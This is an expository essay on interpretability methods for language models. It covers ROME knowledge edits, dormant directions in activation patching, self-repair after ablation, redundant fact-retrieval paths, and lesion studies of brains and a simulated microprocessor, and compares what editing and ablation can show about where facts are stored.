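Whether the model then answers "Rome" depends on how the later layers respond to (0, 3). In ROME, Meng and colleagues choose v to make those layers produce the intended answer, without checking whether the edited layer has ever produced such a vector on ordinary text.

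An edit can therefore work at any layer that receives a signal identifying the tower and can affect the answer. An edit at the last layer cannot affect the answer through the tower's token, because no attention remains to carry the change from "Tower" to the end of the prompt. This probably explains why ROME did badly at that layer in Hase and colleagues' tests and well at all the others.

### How a patch can switch on an unused direction

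Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out how an intervention can open such a route. They studied a narrow form of activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction:

patched = B + (A·u − B·u)u

Here B is the activation on the prompt being tested, A is the activation on another prompt, and u is a vector of length one. The product A·u measures how far A extends along u. Researchers patch this way because models often seem to represent a feature, such as a landmark's city, as a direction across many neurons. If patching along u makes the model answer as though the feature had changed, they usually infer that the model represents the feature along u.

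This inference can fail when u mixes two unrelated directions. Makelov and colleagues call a direction *disconnected* if changing an activation along it never affects the output, and *dormant* if ordinary activations hardly vary along it but an artificial change along it would affect the output.

Suppose an activation has two entries, (x, y). The value of x differs between prompts, but no later component uses it. The value of y is always 0 on ordinary text, but would alter the answer if it changed. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0).

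- Patching from A into B along x gives (1, 0). The output stays the same, because nothing reads x.
- Patching along y leaves (−1, 0) as it was, because y is 0 for both prompts.
- Patching along the diagonal u = (1, 1)/√2 does have an effect. A·u is 1/√2 and B·u is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × u, which is (1, 1). The result is (0, 1).

The diagonal patch has activated y, which neither prompt used. Patching from B into A instead gives (0, −1). The answer therefore moves in a direction that depends on the source prompt, as it would if u carried the feature. The patch takes the difference between the prompts in x, which does not affect the answer, and writes half of it into y, which does.

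### Names in GPT-2

An MLP has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, the vector k has 3,072 entries and the matrix W maps it to 768, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in k's space cannot affect the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a task where a sentence introduces two people, Mary and John, then names John again as the giver of some milk and breaks off before the recipient. The model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

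They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds by gradient descent the direction along which patching best produces a chosen change. Here they wanted the model to answer as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They ran one search in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100% the model on average favours neither name, and above 100% it favours the wrong one.

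| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP as a whole does not carry the signal, since replacing its entire activation made the model slightly more confident of the right name. Yet replacing the activation along one direction inside the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference for that name, and most of this effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. In the residual stream, the disconnected part means whatever the later name-picking heads cannot read, which is a rougher standard because other components also read the residual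 stream.

They then repeated the search on an MLP with random weights, keeping the real MLP's output and adding only the change that the patch produced in the random one. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the trained layer. Random weights hold no learned information about names, so such a direction seems to depend more on the layer's position in the network than on what the layer contains.

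### From patches to weight edits

Makelov and colleagues next tried the method on facts in GPT-2 XL. They took 40 pairs of facts that the model already knew, each pair sharing a relation, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the Colosseum is in Rome". For each pair, they searched one MLP for a direction along which patching from the first subject to the second would make the model give the first subject's answer for the second, such as Paris for the Colosseum.

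Patching along a direction fitted to change the model's answer about a landmark often worked, but removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect. Replacing the MLP's whole activation with one the model had produced for another landmark made a negligible difference. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that restoring a single MLP's output did almost nothing.

A patch of this kind and a ROME edit change the MLP's output in much the same way. For any vector q that enters W, the two changes are

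- edit: (b·q)a, where a is the correction v − Wk and b·q measures how much q resembles the tower's key
- patch: (A·u − q·u)Wu

Each patch adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and the size of the multiple depends on q. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every such patch, there is a rank-one edit that makes the same change to the MLP's output at the patched token. The edit also acts on every other token, but this made a negligible difference to the answers in their tests.

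In the other direction, a patch only approximately matches an edit, because u must have length one, which usually makes the patch too weak. Letting u have any length and replacing q with q − (q·u)u gave a looser intervention that closely imitated ROME in layers 20 to 35 of the model's 48. Removing the disconnected part of u lowered every rewrite score to below 0.001, where 1 is complete success.

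An edit is even less constrained than a patch, because it changes W itself. A direction of k that the old matrix discarded can affect the new matrix's output. The matrix of zeros is the extreme case, since it discarded every direction and the edit still worked.

Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at layers where tracing does not place the fact. Makelov and colleagues explain that any MLP between the point where the subject's identity becomes available and the point where later components read the answer will receive a signal that identifies the subject. Its matrix W can also write in any direction of the residual stream, so an edit there can succeed whether or not the layer holds the fact. They do not consider this a fault in the edit, which is supposed to change the model, but they think it is a mistake to conclude from ROME's success that the edited layer stored the fact.

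They showed that a patch relying on a dormant direction can imitate an edit, but not that any particular edit works that way. The close match also begins at layer 20, just above layer 18, where Meng and colleagues edited this model. They compared edits and patches by rewrite score and by how much each disturbs the MLP's output, but did not test rewordings or neighbouring facts. A dormant pathway could therefore explain why edits succeed at almost every layer without explaining why edits in the middle layers generalise better.

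### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the misleading direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept the algebra but regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent things.

Their main argument uses a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had built as an illustration. It copies its input n to its output by way of three neurons:

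n → (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (n, 0, n) → 2h₂ + h₃ = n

In a toy network from Makelov and colleagues, an input x gives hidden activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The neuron h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose an experimenter patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues treat the h₃ patch as faithful to the network's computation and the diagonal patch as illusory.

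Wu and colleagues applied the test for an illusion to h₃ itself. The output depends only on how far the hidden vector extends along (0, 2, 1), so h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test wrongly classifies the faithful direction as an illusion.

The 20% loss depends on leaving the shortened direction at its length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale such directions to length one before patching. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss worse, but in this network it removes the loss entirely and the output returns to 5. The diagonal then passes the test too, because the output depends on a single direction, and removing the disconnected part of either one leaves the same remainder. The tiny network therefore cannot show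 whether the test works. In GPT-2 Small, where W has 768 outputs instead of one, the test did separate the direction in the MLP from the one in the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues' more general point still holds. The states that a network reaches on real inputs will usually vary partly along disconnected directions, because nothing stops earlier layers from producing variation along them. So a direction is not suspect just because part of it is disconnected.

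They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patch in the MLP removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with around 85% in some of their own work with DAS on another model. The first measure can be large even when the answer doesn't change. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the first measure would show a 50% effect but the answer would stay the same. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the model favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of that preference on a logarithmic scale still leaves it at about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a task like this, and that three components with such an effect would change the answer.

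Wu and colleagues object that each search in the facts experiment used a single pair. A direction fitted to one pair can be expected to swap that pair's answers, and would probably fail on any other. They would train on many facts and test on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did in the name task, where the test sentences used new names, places and wording. This is a fair criticism of the facts experiment as a way of finding how a model represents facts. But it applies equally to ROME, whose search fits v to one fact, so it is no more surprising that a fitted edit can produce "Rome" than that a fitted direction can.

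The two groups agree that the MLP in layer 8 plays little part in the name task, but they differ over what the patch does there. Makelov and colleagues think it creates a signal the layer did not have. They concede that the layer might instead contain two opposite signals that normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. They find this unlikely because it would have to be true of almost every MLP between two communicating components, and because random weights give the same result. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as latent causal structure that a good method ought to find.

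Who is right matters little for the question of storage, because a latent structure that random weights also have cannot be a record of where the Eiffel Tower is. Wu and colleagues also do not challenge the link between patches and rank-one edits in their reply.

### Keeping a perturbation within the natural range

Part of this dispute is about whether an intervention should produce only states that the system could reach by itself. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, proposed such a rule for experiments on the brain. They picture the activity of a group of cells as a point in a space with one axis for each cell. During a given task, the cells' inputs and connections keep the point within a small part of this space. They call this part the intrinsic manifold, and argue that an experimenter who wants to know how the cells control a behaviour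 should keep their activity within it.

They compare the experimenter to a Martian who can move every atom in a clock. Moving atoms one at a time would be a very slow way to learn how the clock works. The Martian would do better to turn a whole cogwheel, keeping its atoms in place relative to one another.

A state that is natural for the stimulated cells will still be unnatural for the larger system, because the other cells have not changed to match. Jazayeri and Afraz accept this, since an experimenter has to vary one part independently of the rest to learn what it does. The requirement that the state be natural therefore applies only to the part under study.

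The tiny network shows how the rule works. There are three ways to patch from input 5 into input 1, and each gives an output of 5:

| Patch | Hidden state | Does it occur naturally? |
|---|---|---|
| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | Yes, on input 5 |
| h₃ only | (1, 0, 5) | Each value does, but not the combination |
| The diagonal | (3, 2, 1) | No, because h₂ is otherwise always 0 |

By this standard the diagonal patch is the least natural of the three. But this assumes that the three neurons are the network's real parts. Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix that one can describe the same hidden state along three other axes, one of which is the diagonal. On those axes, the diagonal patch leaves every coordinate at a value it could naturally take, while the h₃ patch moves a coordinate that is otherwise always 0.

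Makelov and colleagues answer that a description like this would be artificial in a real transformer, because it would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They cite evidence that different kinds of component have different functions. Their answer seems reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about which units matter, and a system's natural range depends on that assumption.

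It is hard to measure directly how often stimulation pushes brain tissue out of its natural range, but *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* estimates this indirectly. The experimenters stimulated about one cubic millimetre of monkeys' inferotemporal cortex and searched for altered pictures that the animals would confuse with the effect of the stimulation. One of these pictures showed the original dog sticking out its tongue. Most showed changes that no natural object would undergo, and an image-recognition program scored only 3 of 20 as natural. The experimenters conclude that the stimulation usually forced the tissue out of its natural range, though they inferred this from the pictures, not from the cells' activity.

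ROME does not follow Jazayeri and Afraz's rule that a perturbation should stay within the natural range of activity, because nothing in its search keeps v close to the vectors that the layer ordinarily produces. The edit can therefore impose an output that the layer would not ordinarily produce, much as long trains of current replaced the motor cortex's own signals. Copying a whole MLP activation from a sentence about the Colosseum keeps that layer within its natural range, but such patches had almost no effect on facts in GPT-2 XL.

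An experiment can still be informative when it pushes a system outside its natural range. The current in MT probably also made cells fire together in ways they rarely do, and it still biased the monkeys' judgements in the direction that the recordings predicted. But success alone is weaker evidence of how the system normally works when the state is unnatural, because later components may respond to that state in ways they never do in ordinary operation.

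### The marks an edit leaves in the weights

The edited weights can also look unnatural. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them by size. A ROME edit adds another rank-one piece, which may be much larger than the rest. In the two-by-two example, the identity matrix consists of two pieces of size 1, and the edit adds one of size √10, or about 3.2.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tests whether real edits stand out like this. The researchers want to detect malicious edits, so they assume that the investigator has the edited model but neither the original matrix nor any record of the edit. They compared the largest piece of each edited matrix with the change ROME made, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, so the largest piece almost matched the edit. It was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where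 the edit was spread over several of the larger pieces.

If the edit lies in the largest pieces, deleting them should bring back the old answer. The researchers tested this on 310 edits in each of four models, deleting 1 to 15 pieces. They also trained a model to name the new answer from the edited matrix alone. To do this, they put 600 edited matrices into the model one at a time, gave it five meaningless tokens instead of a prompt, and adjusted the other weights in the same layer until it produced the answer each matrix had been edited to give.

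| Model | New answer read from the matrix | Old answer back after deleting 1 piece | Old answer back at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 32.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 96.5% | 5.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | 91.2% | 31.9% | 62.9% |

The first column covers matrices the trained model had not seen before. The model needed no prompt about the subject to name the new answer, which the researchers attribute mainly to the edit making that answer far too probable. The deletions also brought the model's other predictions on the edited prompts close to their original values. In GPT-J, the divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, fell from 11.6 to 0.2. The restored answers were not always exact. Llama 3 originally completed a sentence about the athlete Tim Tebow with the New York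 Mets, but after the reversal it gave the New York Jets.

Edited matrices also behave differently on text unrelated to the edit. The researchers gave three of the models 100 passages from Wikipedia, deleted between 0 and 15 of the matrix's largest pieces, and counted how many different continuations each passage received. In GPT-J, the average was 2.46 continuations for edited matrices and 1.37 for unedited ones. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.84 against 1.36.

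These results do not show where the old fact was stored, because undoing the edit brings back the old answer whether the original matrix or another part of the model held the fact. They do show that, at least in the older models, an edit can be an unusually large addition to the weights that someone can find without knowing its content. This counts against treating a weight edit as an artificial copy of learning, the standard that Martin, Grimwood and Morris's mimicry criterion sets for the brain. These experiments compared edited matrices with unedited ones, but a fairer test of that standard would compare an edited matrix with one that had learned the same new fact through ordinary training.

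## Whether removing a component gives better evidence than editing it

Removing a component, or ablation, can make an important part of a model look unimportant, because models often answer correctly without a part that they ordinarily rely on. Ablation still seems a fairer way than editing to find where a model keeps a fact, since it only takes something away, whereas an edit adds something and the editor has usually searched for whatever will work. Some researchers have proposed ablation as the gold standard for evidence about how models work.

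### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. The first is the layer's direct effect, meaning how far its output alone raises or lowers the final score of the model's preferred word. They could calculate this because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. For the second, they ablated the layer by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts, ran the rest of the model as usual, and recorded how far the score fell.

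For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect on the model's output than the layer's direct effect. It should have had at least as large an effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effects after an ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer promoted the right word more strongly, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late MLPs, which ordinarily suppress the model's preferred word, suppressed it less once the attention layer promoting that word was gone.

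In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributes 2 points lowers the score by only about 0.6. The share that came from each change varied with depth. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation followed the size of the loss most closely, almost all of it came from MLPs suppressing the score less than they normally do, and little came from other components taking over.

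Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models and tested them on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the head's contribution to the right word's score minus the drop in that score when the head was removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

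Some of the repair came from simple arithmetic. Before a transformer turns its last vector into scores, it divides the vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the vector shortens it, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's effect

Suppose the old score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Much of the remaining compensation came from small groups of neurons, different ones on different prompts, that ordinarily oppose the head and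 do so less when it is removed.

Nobody has settled why models behave this way. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who first saw it in GPT-2 Small, suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can compensate. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it signals to the others that it is done. Heads with very basic jobs, such as looking at the previous word, don't seem to have this kind of backup. Rushing and Nanda also warn that an ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and that some apparent repair may be a side effect of this.

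Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that one mechanism explains most of it. A component that switches on when a signal disappears and a component that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength would look the same after a deletion, because a deletion tests only one strength. So they varied the strength. In four models judging whether statements were true, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons' signal to its normal value (λ = 1), to a neutral value (λ = 0), or to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured what each later component r contributed:

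contribution of r = own + γ × λ

A component that opposes the signal has a negative slope γ. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. On this account, the opposing components were already active before the ablation, and their opposition weakens when the signal is removed.

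The researchers had picked the 81 components because of their links with words for truth and falsity, and judging whether a statement is true is a different task from recalling where a tower stands. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the response to the change in the divisor. This is far below the earlier estimate, but the two research groups removed different things and used different text.

Other evidence suggests that opposition between parts is normal. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, on nearly every token of ordinary text. This correction is absent at the start of training and grows during it. But it is also absent from the GPT-2 family, where Kevin Wang and colleagues first saw backup behaviour, so it can't fully explain that behaviour.

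### How it differs from recovery in a brain

Brains also compensate for damage, but they usually need time, and they change in the process. Otchy and colleagues' finches recovered their song over days, and the monkeys with a silenced LIP needed a few hundred trials. A language model compensates in the same run in which the part is removed, before it produces a word. It does this without learning anything, because its later layers compute what they always would from the inputs they receive.

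A neuroscientist can sometimes catch a deficit before the animal compensates for it, as Jeurissen and colleagues did. A language model's first answer already includes any compensation. To measure the loss without compensation, a researcher has to hold the later parts of the model at the values they had in an undisturbed run.

### When either of two parts is enough

An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret because other parts of the model may compensate for the missing one. Two parts, A and B, might be involved in a fact in any of three ways.

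| Part removed | Either A or B is enough | A feeds B, and both must work | Neither A nor B is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| A | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| B | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| A and B | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |

An experimenter who removes one part at a time sees the same results in the first column as in the last. If the model kept a full copy of the fact in A and another in B, single ablations would suggest that it kept the fact in neither. Only removing both reveals the difference. One can express this as an interaction, where d is the damage that a removal does:

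interaction = d(A and B) − d(A) − d(B)

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the interaction is 1 when either part alone is enough for a right answer, −1 when one part feeds the other, and 0 when neither matters.

Real components overlap only partly, but the same calculation shows the overlap. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, which had to complete a range of years with a later year. Removing the MLP in layer 1 lowered the model's preference for a correct year by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. For the MLPs in layers 1 and 3, the combined effect was less than the sum, as one would expect if the later one depends on the earlier one's output.

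The overlap is larger in the name task that Makelov and colleagues used, with its sentence about Mary and John. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the effects of removing each head alone, added together.

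Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be impossible to tell from an irrelevant part if one examines each part only in the intact model. They therefore score each head by how much its importance grows once the main heads are gone:

score = damage from removing the head after the main heads − damage from removing it alone

They used this to rank the 141 remaining heads. If one picks a known backup head and some other head at random, the score ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. As a control, they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the score's success rate fell from 94% to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general.

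The method requires knowing the main heads in advance, but someone trying to locate a fact would not know them. The main heads and their backups also copy a name from the prompt, so they store nothing about Mary. This example shows that redundancy can keep ablation from revealing a component's role, but redundancy could work differently for a fact the model recalls from its weights.

### Paths that skip layers

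Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for redundancy in fact recall by reversing the usual ablation: they disabled as many layers as they could and kept the few that still gave the right answer. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German". The procedure changes only the vectors at the tokens of the subject's name.

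1. *Lock.* Take the name's vectors as they stand after some layer and copy them into all later layers, so that those layers can do no further work on the name. Find the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German".
2. *Isolate.* Run the model on the same sentence about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and save the vectors at his name. Then choose a few layers. Feed Merkel's starting vectors directly into the first chosen layer, feed its output into the next chosen layer, and give all the skipped layers Gates's vectors. If the model still answers "German", it can do without the skipped layers.
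3. *Search.* From the starting vectors, jump as far ahead as possible without losing the answer, and repeat from there. In their illustration, jumping straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, and the next jump reaches layer 8.

The result is a minimal path, a set of layers where removing any one spoils the answer. On average, LLaMA finished processing the name by layer 4.6 and Qwen by layer 8.0. The average path had 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the starting vectors as a step. Paths skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of cases for LLaMA and 78.6% for Qwen.

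They then let the search continue past the layer that locking had identified. It found a second path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much deeper, at layer 13.9 on average in LLaMA and 18.1 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still gave the right answer. The search is greedy (it takes the longest jump available at each step), so it probably misses other paths.

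One further test counts against the idea that a model looks up a fact once and then carries it forward. In this test, all the later layers received the name's vectors from the end of a path, while all the earlier layers received Gates's vectors. The answer was wrong for 44.5% of the facts in LLaMA and 56.1% in Qwen. In those cases, the model must also have used the name's vectors from layers along the path when processing the rest of the sentence.

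Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts in a distributed way, but their experiment shows only that the processing is distributed. They acknowledge that a layer on a path may extract part of the fact from its weights, prepare the vectors so that a later layer can extract it, or turn what another layer extracted into a usable form. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these roles, so a path of six steps could contain a single layer that stores Merkel's mother tongue, while the others identify her.

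The alternative paths may also be dormant. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use them in an ordinary run or whether they are left over from training. Where the paths end depends partly on the method. In LLaMA, they ended at layer 17.7 on average when the skipped layers received Merkel's most recent vectors, and at layer 13.9 when those layers received Gates's.

They offer their results as an explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a fact doesn't show where best to edit it. They think an edit succeeds because it intervenes at a necessary stage of processing, even if the model doesn't store the knowledge there. This is plausible, but they did not edit any facts to test it. Their explanation implies that an edit should work better at a layer on a fact's path than at one the path skips. It also doesn't easily account for late edits. ROME worked at nearly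 every layer of GPT-J, including layers far deeper than those at which LLaMA and Qwen finish with the name. GPT-J may differ from these models, but Makelov and colleagues' explanation accounts for late edits more easily because it doesn't require the edited layer to be on the fact's path.

### Judging ablations by the errors of stroke patients

Ablation results are hard to check because nobody has an independent account of what a model's parts do. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) propose checking them against evidence from people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Neurologists have studied for over a century which brain damage goes with which language errors, and researchers can classify a damaged language model's errors in the same way.

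1. They trained a statistical model on patients to predict, from the kinds of errors a person makes, how much damage there is in each of 24 language regions. They used 214 patients for a picture-naming test and 184 for a sentence-completion test.
2. They damaged one layer at a time of a language model with 13 billion weights that can also process images. They multiplied a random selection of the layer's weights by random factors, varying the number of weights and the size of the factors.
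3. They gave the damaged model the same tests and sorted its mistakes into the same categories. Calling a sheep a "goat" is a semantic error, for example, and calling it a "sheeb" is a phonemic one.
4. They fed these errors to the statistical model, which returned a predicted brain lesion. They compared it with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar, and with the average lesions of five random patients.

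The predicted lesion resembled matched patients' lesions more than random patients' lesions in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence conditions, where chance would give about half. On average, matching raised the correlation by only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

This comparison inherits the bias from blood vessels that Mah and colleagues measured in lesion maps. A region can appear in a predicted lesion only because strokes that cause such errors usually damage it as well. This doesn't harm predictions of where the damage lies, but it undermines inferences about what the region does. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring regions share a blood supply. They found that semantic errors pointed to one group of language regions and phonemic errors to another, as they do in people, but they concede that this pattern may simply come from the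 patients' data.

A more basic weakness is that the statistical model had learned from these same patients which lesions go with which errors. An actor who imitated a patient's mistakes would also get a predicted lesion like those of patients who make such mistakes. The match therefore shows mainly that the damaged model's errors fall within the human range. It is little evidence about the layer that produced them, because the prediction doesn't depend on which layer was damaged. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to start from patients' errors and see whether patients with the same kind of deficit consistently match damage to the same layers. Fridriksson and one of his co-authors have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.

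Redundancy also makes their results hard to interpret. Damage to the first five layers did relatively little harm, which they take to mean that these layers are either redundant or less critical. Damaging one layer at a time can't show which. Human stroke data wouldn't help, because patients' errors also show only what the remaining tissue could not make up for.

### The claims that each method can support

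A successful edit is good evidence that a site can drive an answer. Ablation adds little to that evidence, but it is a better way to test whether the site is needed. If the model no longer gives the right answer once the site is removed, the site was needed, at least with the other components unchanged and with that particular replacement for the site's output. Editing can't show this, because an edited site still works and produces a different output.

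Neither removing nor editing a component reliably shows whether the model uses it. GPT-2 Small uses its three main name-copying heads whenever it completes a sentence by repeating a name, yet removing them reduces its preference for the right name by only about a tenth. Removing a component can also do damage by putting later layers into unfamiliar states, even if the component itself contributed little. Better evidence comes from calculating what each component adds to the answer in undisturbed runs, as McGrath and colleagues did, and then using ablations to check whether anything depends on it. These calculations also reveal components that work against the model's answer.

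Ablation can't show that a site stores a fact either, because a layer that only recognises the name "Eiffel Tower" would be just as necessary as one that holds the tower's location. But it can support a negative conclusion that editing cannot. If a model still answers "Paris" with a layer removed, that layer was not the model's only possible source for the answer, even if editing the same layer successfully changes the answer.

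## Whether the methods recover answers that are already known

Editing, ablation and causal tracing can locate the same fact in different places, and in an ordinary language model nobody knows where the fact really is. Researchers can therefore first test a method on a system they already understand. If it gives wrong answers there, they have less reason to trust it on a brain or a language model. Two researchers tested the methods of neuroscience this way on an old computer chip. Others have since built similar tests for language models, mostly by putting information into weights they chose.

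### Breaking one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 group had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) connect. The simulation follows that wiring closely enough to run old video games, and an experimenter can read or change the state of any transistor at any moment.

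Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They repeated the lesion experiment for every transistor.

1. Force the transistor permanently on, so that it can no longer switch.
2. Start each of the three games.
3. Check whether the chip gets far enough to draw the game's first frame. If it doesn't, count that game as lost.

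| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game lost | 186 | 5% |
| Two games lost | 200 | 6% |
| All three games lost | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude from these results that the 186 transistors in the second row are where the chip keeps particular games, or that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". A transistor helps to carry out a simple operation that any program may use, such as adding two binary digits. Suppose that one transistor matters only when an addition carries a digit into the highest place. If Donkey Kong needs such an addition before its first frame and the other two games don't, breaking the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong of the three. It would also stop any other game that needed the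 same addition while starting up.

The game is a list of instructions stored in a memory separate from the processor, which reads them one after another. So the transistor is needed at least to start Donkey Kong, but it stores nothing about the game.

The first row of the table can mislead as well, because the test covered only the moments before the first frame, and some of the 1,565 transistors may matter later in a game. A transistor stuck on is also not quite the same as a missing one. It keeps sending a signal, which may disrupt working circuits, much as removing Gregory's resistor made his radio howl.

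The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had made a similar point about his field in the essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). As Jonas and Kording describe it, he imagined biologists collecting a large number of identical radios, shooting them with metal particles at short range, and listing which damaged component went with which fault. They would still not know how a radio works. Jonas and Kording chose a processor instead because a radio is much simpler than a nervous system.

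### What the other methods found

They also tried several methods that only observe the chip or its wiring, and most of the results looked like results from real brains.

An algorithm for sorting nerve cells by their connections sorted some of the chip's transistors into several types. Some of the groups made sense. One, for example, contained the transistors that hold a value from one clock cycle to the next. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mixture of local and global wiring.

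For the tuning analysis, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared a transistor's spiking rate with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, as cells in visual cortex do. Jonas and Kording show five examples, none of which directly helps set a pixel's brightness, and suggest that the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. Lindsay gives a similar warning about sharply tuned units in artificial networks, but Jonas and Kording already knew the right answer.

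A model that assumed transistors act independently failed badly at predicting the joint activity of 64 transistors, even though pairs were only weakly correlated. Averaging activity over small regions of the chip gave rhythms that differed between regions. Some neuroscientists interpret similar rhythms in the brain as signs of communication, but the chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation.

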